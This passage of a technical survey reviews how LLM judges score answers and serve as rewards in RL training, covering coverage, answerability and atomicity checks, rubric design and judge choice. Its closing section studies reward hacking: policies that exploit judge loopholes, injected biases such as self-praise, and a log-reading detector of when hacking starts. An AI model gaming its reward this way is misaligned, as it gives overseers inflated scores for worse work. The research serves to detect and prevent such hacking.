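The competition also invited teams to build automatic judges of how many subtopics a single passage covers. The best of the 36 entries reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors. The organizers describe this agreement as limited, though it isn't an ordinary percentage because they count ties separately from agreements.

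### Choosing the more complete answer

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of comparison that GRPO depends on. Its benchmark has 7,323 pairs of long answers to exam and forum questions in English and Chinese. The researchers deliberately picked answers of similar quality. Annotators checked both answers in each pair against a reference answer and chose the more factual and complete of the two, or declared a tie.

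| Judge | Accuracy, average of both languages |
|---|---|
| Three people with doctorates | 79.9% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 52.6% |

Qwen2.5-32B is the same size as DecomposeRL's judge and one generation older. It beat simple word overlap by less than eight points and was 20 points less accurate than people. Ties were the hardest cases. In a separate analysis of seven language models, none recognized more than 9.2% of the English pairs that annotators had called ties. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The benchmark's labels combine completeness with factual accuracy, so the results can't show which of the two was harder to judge.

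*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether models can notice what is missing. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was gone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. Scores reached 87% on poems and 96% on number sequences, but no model got above 40% on changes to computer code. Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of DecomposeRL's judge, averaged 23.1%.

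Added lines were far easier to find. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. Marking each gap with a placeholder also raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism can focus only on text that is present, not on a gap. This would also explain Zhang's results, because a list of the reference's claims gives the judge text to focus on for each claim that may be missing.

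Newer scores are scarce. The top score on the project's leaderboard, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, is still 71.2%. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a May 2026 average of 81.1% for a system that uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works through code. The system scored nearly 99% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 45% on code changes. A program that compares two texts line by line can easily find a deleted verse, but it can't tell whether a set of freely worded answers covers a claim. DecomposeRL's judge reads only a few short answers, so its task is in some ways easier than AbsenceBench's.

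The direct evidence for coverage judges is good when they rank whole systems, moderate when they check a single answer against a written list, and weak when they check one without a list. DecomposeRL's judge has to write its own list of the parts of each claim, and nobody has checked those lists.

### Answerability: the right labels exist, but the test is missing

There is less evidence on judging answerability. The human ratings in *QGEval* could be used to test Qwen3-32B with little effort, since the raters saw the source passage. The test would need extra unanswerable questions, though, because most of the ratings are perfect and a judge that approved every question would agree with nearly all of them.

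While building a recent benchmark, Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out unclear questions and measured its accuracy at 97%. GPT-4o judged only whether each question was clearly worded, without a document to check for the answer, so this figure doesn't measure how well it judges answerability from a text. "Which books did *Animal Farm* beat to its Hugo?" would easily pass this filter, although the web text about Orwell doesn't contain the answer.

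Tests of whether a document supports a statement come closer to a direct test, since they also depend on finding information in a text. In the 2025 TREC competition, the open model GPT-OSS-120B checked whether each sentence of an answer had support in the document it cited. Its scores ranked the systems much as the assessors' did, but Upadhyay and colleagues again found more disagreement on individual questions. On LLM-AggreFact, which uses human labels for a similar task, the 32B baseline that Roy Dipta and colleagues tested was wrong roughly one time in five.

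Answerability may be easier to judge than support, because the judge only has to find the answer, not compare it with a statement. The difficult cases are probably those where the document covers the right topic but lacks one detail. A policy learning to ask more specific questions will produce many of these cases. The evidence so far makes a competent answerability judge plausible, but it doesn't include an error rate for them.

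### Atomicity: people have to agree on it first

Atomicity has the weakest support of the three. The TREC studies come closest to a direct test, because both GPT-4o and the assessors had to write nuggets of one fact each. But the studies measure how well a model writes atomic statements, not how well it recognizes them in another model's output.

GPT-4o's prompt specified "atomic" nuggets of one to 12 words, but a nugget that short can still contain several facts. One nugget, that African rulers "captured and sold slaves to European traders", contains two actions. Another, from the 2025 competition, in which several models wrote the nuggets, lists three things that business interests shape, "athlete pay, media rights, and management structures". The assessors' work that year included splitting such nuggets.

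But people don't always choose the smaller unit. The edited list for the question about African rulers includes the nugget that they sold slaves to European traders, as well as separate nuggets for selling war captives, criminals and debtors. An answer that mentions only slaves gets full credit for the general nugget and none for the other three. Whether the sale of slaves is one fact or several depends on how much detail the assessor wants.

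On the 20 questions where assessors wrote the nuggets themselves, they averaged 13.7 nuggets per question and 8.5 tokens per nugget, while GPT-4o averaged 18.7 nuggets and 7.2 tokens. These averages don't show that people split facts more finely than the model does either. They are only a rough guide to how finely each divided the material, because part of the difference may be that GPT-4o included more facts.

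Splitting a text can also lose part of it without anyone noticing. One question in the 2025 competition asks how equipment, training and mindset affect both athletes and the popularity of different sports. Taken literally, that is six questions, because each of the three factors could affect both athletes and popularity. The published list of subtopics, which GPT-4.1 wrote and people then reviewed, has four entries for this sentence. Only one mentions popularity, and it covers only equipment.

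Pradeep and colleagues didn't have two assessors label the same material, so their study can't show how often people agree on where one fact ends and the next begins. That agreement rate matters for DecomposeRL too, because if two people agree on only 80% of questions, a judge that matches one of them 80% of the time may be as good as a person. Training a policy to satisfy that judge would still teach it one particular idea of atomicity. A useful test would have several people label the same questions, including enough compound ones that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

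## Rubric rewards: whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Those tests measured judges without using them to train models. A few recent experiments test whether a more accurate judge trains a better model, as one would expect. They use rubric rewards, in which an LLM judge marks a response against a list of criteria written for that particular prompt, usually by another model. DecomposeRL's atomicity checklist is similar but simpler, with the same five criteria for every question.

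### One verdict per criterion

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the general form. A prompt $x$ comes with $k$ criteria, each with a weight $w_j$. The judge reads a response $y$ and sets $c_j$ to 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it doesn't:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A response that meets every criterion earns 1. Magomere and colleagues use the same weighted average for each subclaim in the JPMorgan decomposer. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from long and short rubrics comparable, but it doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because all rollouts for one prompt share a rubric and GRPO's normalization cancels any common factor.

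One of the medical prompts is about how much bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood needs in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is risky. The table lists the seven criteria with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. Answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends about 150 and adds one sentence about the risk of correcting too quickly.

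| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | Unclear | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | No |
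| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3, so answer B scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Answer A scores 0.32 with a strict judge and 0.45 with one that accepts the calculation without the adjusted dose. With the second judge, answer A, which is dangerous, scores only 0.04 less than answer B, which is safe.

The rubric is partly at fault. Its fourth criterion isn't atomic, which makes the verdict unclear. The third and seventh criteria largely repeat each other, so answer B's single sentence about risk earns 1.6 points, while the correct dose earns only 1.0.

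Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Besides the formula, they tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this method beat a rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. In a smaller experiment, the policy scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% with only a reference answer, 32.0% with only a rubric, and 35.9% with a rubric based on a reference answer. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so exact weights may not matter much.

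These experiments also gave an early sign that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. With rubrics, the policy trained with a 7B Qwen judge scored 26.7%, compared with 25.0% with a 14B judge and 26.2% with a 32B one, although larger judges were generally still more accurate at picking the better of two answers. The gaps between the policies are small enough to be chance, though.

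### Less accurate ratings, better policies

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at ShanghaiTech University and the research institute BIGAI directly tested whether more accurate judges train better models. They measured judges' accuracy under different instructions and trained policies on the resulting rewards. They used two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two training judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. The training prompts came from Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science sets.

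Policies trained on medicine were then tested on HealthBench and 500 held-out medical prompts. Those trained on science were tested on ResearchQA, which covers 75 academic fields, and 500 held-out science prompts. Two policies, two judges and four tests make 16 comparisons for each change to the instructions.

In the standard version, the judge looks at one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then answers true or false. Replacing true or false with a rating from 0 to 10 gave the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That alone is weak evidence, since a coin would come up heads at least ten times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. The results for the two judges separately are more interesting:

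| Training judge | Settings where ratings were more accurate | Tests where ratings gave the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

For both judges, the more accurate format was usually the worse one for training.

This can happen because accuracy is measured differently for each format. A true-or-false verdict is accurate if it matches the gold label, while a rating gets partial credit for being close, so missing by one point counts as 0.9. A judge that rated every criterion two points too low would have an accuracy of only 0.8, but GRPO would cancel the error. Conversely, a judge that is usually right sometimes gives several different responses the same reward, so GRPO can't learn which of them is better.

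### Tied rewards

Zhang and colleagues think ratings help mainly by reducing such ties. In their example, eight rollouts earn rewards of 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once, so 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. GRPO gives each of the six top rollouts an advantage of 0.47, the one that earned 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the one that earned 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but gets no information about which of the six is best.

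Ratings can separate responses that partly meet a criterion to different degrees. The bicarbonate rubric requires the patient's weight and three blood values. An answer with only the weight fails a true-or-false check, and so does an answer with the weight and two of the values. If the judge rates them 2 and 7, their rewards differ by 0.7 × 0.5/5.3, or about 0.07. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

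*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also gets more out of a true-or-false verdict, by estimating how much each token of the response contributed to it and dividing the reward accordingly. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the ResearchQA score from 65.9 to 68.9.

But ties don't fully explain the results. When the judge gave its verdict before its critique, the policy did best in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two shared first places. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, this order beat the standard one in all eight comparisons, even though it produced more ties in all four settings.

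An even clearer case is GPT-OSS-20B judging Qwen3-1.7B on medicine. When the judge wrote no critique at all, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups had eight identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. With the critique first, the figures were 35% and 6%. Yet the trained policies scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on the held-out prompts. (The tie rates come from one run per setting, while the scores are averages over several.)

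Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. That fits the results, since putting the verdict before the critique helped the 3B judge most, while with GPT-OSS-20B this order did best in only half of the comparisons, and by small margins. DecomposeRL's judge writes its justification before its verdict, but it has 32B parameters, more than either of these judges, so there is little reason to expect much gain from reversing the order.

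With the 3B judge, asking for a critique after the verdict produced a better policy than asking for none in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. This is odd because a model writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't influence the verdict. Either the request itself changes how the judge decides, or training runs vary enough to produce this pattern by chance.

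### Judging criteria together

The judge can also assess the whole rubric in one reply. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so this replaces seven or eight calls with one. Judging the whole rubric at once reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings, and training with it produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

Judging criteria together mostly hurt the 3B judge, which accepted more of them, especially those in the first half of the list. On science prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. DecomposeRL's 32B judge also answers its five atomicity checks together. This is probably safe for a model that size and such a short list, but it would be easy to test.

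Zhang and colleagues repeated all three experiments with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. Ratings did better on three of four tests, and so did giving the verdict before the critique. Judging criteria together did better on two tests, and judging them separately did better on the other two. These figures are weaker evidence because each is the best of several scores taken at different points in training.

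The group also used judges without training the policy, by keeping whichever of its several responses the judge scored highest. The average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 with 40. This looks far better than Landesberg's result with GPT-5, but these judges saw the same rubric as the final grader, which makes choosing much easier.

The study's gold labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than from people, by majority vote for true-or-false verdicts and by average for ratings. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with these stronger models, and a mistake they share would count as correct. GPT-OSS-120B also scored the trained policies, which may unfairly favour those trained with GPT-OSS-20B, a judge from the same family, over those trained with the Qwen judge. This matters less when comparing two formats with the same judge.

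### The choice of judge

An experiment at Berkeley shows how much the final grader can matter. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics and trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different judges. They graded the policies' HealthBench answers with GPT-4o-mini, then regraded most of them with GLM-5.3-Flash, which belongs to a different family from all the training judges. Scores are percentages:

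| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, combined | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The untrained policy scored 25.7 under the first grader. In the main comparison, which leaves out GPT-4o, scores differ by up to 4.3 points across five judges, about half the gain over the untrained policy from training with the best of them.

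With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scores highest of the single-judge policies, just ahead of the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the independent grader, it scores 2.4 points below the DeepSeek-V3.1 policy, and the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o drops by five points. The two GPT-trained policies had apparently learned to produce outputs that GPT models score highly. GPT-4o is larger and more expensive than GPT-4o-mini, but the policy trained with it scored lower with both graders.

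The scores have no margin of error for variation between training runs. The published intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of test prompts, so part of the 4.3-point spread may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Combining two judges

Averaging two judges' scores didn't correct for their individual quirks. A policy trained on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores reached 30.7, between the 29.6 and 33.8 reached by training with each judge separately. Liu and colleagues therefore made two changes.

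The first is to give a confident judge more weight. Each judge rates the response from 1 to 5, and the software reads the probability of each rating. As in G-Eval, this gives an average rating, $E_j$ for judge $j$. It also gives a variance, $\text{Var}_j$, which is large when the judge is torn between different ratings. The reward is a weighted average, divided by the top rating:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}_j}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{5} \cdot \frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

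Suppose judge A assigns equal probability to ratings of 3 and 5, while judge B assigns all its probability to 3. Judge A's average rating is 4 and its variance is 1, so its weight is 0.5. Judge B's weight is 1. The combined rating is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3)/1.5, or 3.33, compared with a plain average of 3.5. The reward is 0.67.

The second change is to ignore responses on which the judges disagree strongly. In the medical experiments, the limit on disagreement was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The two judges above are one point apart, so the response stays. If judge B's score had been exactly 2, the response would have received the average reward of the remaining responses in its group, which would have made its advantage zero.

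With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, confidence weighting alone produced a score of 33.0, slightly below the score with either judge separately. Adding the filter raised it to 36.4. The judges cost $4.46 for this run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone.

The combination came first with both graders, which is encouraging, but the supporting experiments are erratic. When the same two judges gave whole-number ratings with the filter on, the score was only 29.5. In a test of different limits with Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping 2% of responses lowered the score from 31.4 to 27.3, while dropping 5% raised it to 33.0. There is no obvious reason why removing a few responses should hurt and removing a few more should help. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, and it could also account for much of the 2.5-point gain over the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a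 set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Liu and colleagues did repeat the training five times, and the combined judges' advantage was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

In one case where the judges disagreed, the prompt asks whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric requires a clear statement that they should not. A response argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In four runs with this pair of judges, the filter removed about a quarter of responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those removed.

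So the filter mostly removes cases where GPT-4o-mini is too lenient or DeepSeek too strict. In the bone-marrow case, DeepSeek was right according to the rubric. The filter discarded the response, which kept the bad reward out of training but also meant the policy received no penalty.

### Rubrics that miss or repeat criteria

Even a perfect judge gives a poor reward if the rubric is poor. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) demonstrated this with JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better. Without a rubric, GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time. With a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, worse than guessing. Ties may explain part of the drop, because vague criteria often apply to both answers, and a pair counts as decided only if one answer has a higher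 total.

Letting the rubric writer see sample answers raised accuracy to 66.8%. Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics in several steps:

1. If more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, a model proposes two narrower criteria.
2. A filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's.
3. Another filter removes criteria that largely repeat or contradict existing ones.
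4. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The instructions for writing criteria also require each criterion to be atomic. Their example is a criterion that George Washington was the first US president and served two terms, which the model should split into two criteria.

More criteria help only if they add something new. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate. If all $m$ criteria are equally informative and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the limit depends on the equivalent number of independent criteria:

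$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are worth only 3.0.

Shen and colleagues therefore give correlated criteria less weight. Suppose two of three criteria correlate at 0.9 and the third is independent of both. With equal weights, the correlated pair gets 67% of the total weight. Their method gives each of the pair a weight of 0.73 and the third a weight of 1, which reduces the pair's share to 59%. If the pair measures the same thing, 50% would be fair, so the correction is only partial.

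GPT-4o reached 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench with refined rubrics and these weights. Training with better rubrics also produced better models. The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. BiGGen Bench is a general test of open-ended tasks, and HealthBench-Hard contains the hardest HealthBench conversations.

| Source of the reward | GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench | BiGGen Bench | HealthBench-Hard |
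|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 77.9 | 55.9 |
| Judge without a rubric | 55.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Rubric based on sample answers | 66.8 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Refined rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 81.3 | 60.1 |
| Refined rubric, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 82.8 | 61.7 |

Here more accurate judges also train better models, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with ratings. The results probably differ because the researchers changed different things. A better rubric gives the judge more information about what a good answer contains, which helps however its verdicts are used. Switching from true-or-false verdicts to ratings keeps the same criteria but makes the scores finer, which matters more for GRPO than for a test of accuracy.

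The paper also reports that the training reward rose by about 150% to 160% with refined rubrics and by 10% to 20% with older ones. That comparison means little because each policy was scored on a different rubric, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

Too much refinement can make a rubric worse. One prompt asks for a sales email about website speed, "as short as possible". The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one has 30, including criteria that ask for a metaphor or story, statistics, case studies and details of the technology. Only one is mainly about brevity, and the 100-word limit is gone. An email that met most of these criteria would be too long to satisfy the user's main request. The filter also failed to remove obvious repeats. Two criteria are about search rankings, and two are about tailoring the email to the recipient's business.

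DecomposeRL has the same problem with claims. Splitting a requirement into atomic parts makes each part easier to judge, but also gives more weight to whatever splits into the most parts.

### Ratings, checklists and DecomposeRL

Roy Dipta and colleagues found a checklist more robust than a rating from 0 to 10. That finding and Zhang and colleagues' results can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two groups compared different things. Roy Dipta and colleagues replaced a single overall atomicity rating with five narrow checks, while Zhang and colleagues started with narrow criteria and compared two ways of scoring each one. A designer could follow both by keeping the five checks and rating each from 0 to 10.

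Ratings might not help much with atomicity. DecomposeRL's checklist already has six possible scores, and several of its checks have no useful intermediate scores. A question either joins two things with "and" or it doesn't, so a rating of 6 for that check would mostly be noise. A medical answer, however, can be more or less complete, so a rating can measure a real difference.

Exact ties are also rarer in DecomposeRL than in these experiments, because its diversity reward varies continuously, so two different sets of questions will almost never have identical totals. The problem remains, though, because if eight rollouts get the same scores from the judge and the rules, tiny differences in diversity determine which ones training reinforces.

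Ratings are more promising for answerability. DecomposeRL's judge must give a question 0 whether the document answers it partly or not at all. When the policy can't yet write a fully answerable question for a claim, a rating would at least reward the closest attempt.

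## Reward hacking: what happens when training exploits a judge

Researchers usually test a judge on texts that exist before training starts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one kind of bad question, and 1% of the policy's questions before training are of that kind. In a test on those questions, the errors lower the judge's accuracy by one percentage point, and few people would reject it for that. But GRPO makes highly rewarded outputs more common, and if the policy ends up writing only questions of that kind, the judge will be wrong every time.

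In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give a real example using judges that check math answers against a reference. On ordinary answers, one judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% and another 93.3%. The researchers used each judge to train the same three starting policies on hard problems. The policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted certain worthless answers far more often, but these almost never appear among ordinary test answers.

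### A rising reward and falling quality

Reward hacking is older than LLM judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it in reward models, which are networks trained to score text, usually from human preferences. Because human labels are expensive, the study used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold standard instead. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of texts, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

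The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. By this formula, the policy loses its entire gain once it has moved about 2.7 times as far as at the peak. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, so DecomposeRL may not lose much protection by setting that penalty to zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs when a policy learns directly from preferences, without a reward model.

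LLM judges produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science, the score from Sonnet fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

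Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut earns reward every time. On science, dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the remedy slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many of a policy's gains were false. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

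| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | False share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | From 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | From 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, GPT-4o-mini judged most criteria correctly before training, but by the end most of its new credits were false. The stronger judge did much better, so the choice of judge matters a lot, though no judge was safe from exploitation. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the false credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion, which is a good argument for atomic criteria.

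A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding.

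### CHERRL: adding a known bias

In all these experiments, the training judge has many unknown biases, so it is hard to tell which one the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding a bias on purpose. Their test environment, CHERRL, comes from Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities. It calculates the reward as follows:

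$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b_{\text{target}}$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's score from 0 to 1, which Wang and colleagues call the clean reward. A second judge checks only for one chosen feature and sets $b_{\text{target}}$ to 1 if the output has it and 0 otherwise. The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so an answer with a clean reward of 0.9 but without the feature loses to one with a clean reward of 0.6 and the feature, which scores 1.1. The researchers train the policy on the sum, called the proxy reward, but can track both parts.

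They tested four biases:

- lexical, for specific words or phrases
- format, for a particular structure
- tone, for friendly or blessing phrases
- self-praise, for statements that the answer is good

They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

Wang and colleagues define hacking as beginning when the average gap between proxy and clean reward reaches a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring outputs contain the feature. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about 20% of all outputs earned the bonus. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the feature (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they found the first step at which both conditions hold, and they defined the onset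 as the most common of these steps.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The last column shows the estimate of a detector described below.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 combinations | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 132 |
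| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 482 |

The damage varied by bias. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge alone. With the self-praise bias, it scored 36.1, below its starting score. With the lexical and tone biases, it scored 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of the gain but staying above its starting score.

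General benchmarks didn't always reveal the problem. The policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following, but its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, went from 10.3 before training to 10.5 after.

### Why some biases are found sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how often a feature accompanies good answers. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio:

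$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{1 - p_{\text{good}}} \div \frac{p_{\text{poor}}}{1 - p_{\text{poor}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{poor}}$ are the shares of good and poor answers that have the feature. An answer counts as good if its clean reward is above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means good and poor answers have the feature equally often. The ratio of 0.53 for self-praise on VerInstruct would arise if, for example, 8% of good answers and 14% of poor ones contained it.

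Because GRPO reinforces whole outputs, a friendly phrase that often appears in good answers becomes more common. Self-praise appears more often in poor answers, so the clean reward discourages it. If self-praising answers were 0.3 points worse on average, only 0.2 points of the bonus would be left to reinforce self-praise.

The explanation is plausible, and within each dataset the onsets come in the predicted order. With three runs per dataset, though, there is a 1 in 36 probability of this happening by chance. Repeats of two settings with other bonus sizes support the explanation less. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct, yet the policy exploited the lexical bias much sooner. This comparison isn't decisive either, because the datasets differ.

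The onset of reward hacking can also vary by chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found substantial differences between repeated runs in coding, so CHERRL's gap between steps 68 and 91 may mean little.

The odds ratio also leaves out how often the policy produces the feature at all. Lyu and colleagues combine that frequency with the judge's error rate:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{outputs per step} \times \text{share with the flaw} \times \text{share of those the judge accepts}$$

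With 256 outputs per step, a flaw that occurs in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time produces about six false rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that hacking did not appear in two settings because the rewarded features were rare there.

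A policy may exploit some biases more slowly than others after finding them. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the format. The format bias also spread slowest in training, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast it spread.

### Finding the onset from training logs

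Ordinary training has no clean reward for comparison, so Wang and colleagues built a detector, an LLM agent that reads the prompts, outputs, total scores and rubrics in a training log. It compares early and late outputs, looks for a suspicious pattern, counts how often the pattern occurs at different training steps and narrows down when it began.

With Qwen3.5-plus, the detector's estimates of the six onsets were off by 20 steps on average, and four fell within the range from the 12 combinations. Most of the error came from the format bias, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define. General coding agents reading the same logs were less accurate, with average errors ranging from 33 steps with Qwen3.5-plus to 70 with Claude Haiku. Two simpler monitors, which examined a fixed sample of outputs, missed three of the six cases. A search by the main detector cost about five cents.

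These results are encouraging but don't include a false-alarm rate, because all six logs contained hacking. The two settings without hacking would have been an obvious way to test for false alarms. The detector also analyzed runs only after they had finished, so the experiment doesn't show how soon it would detect hacking during training.

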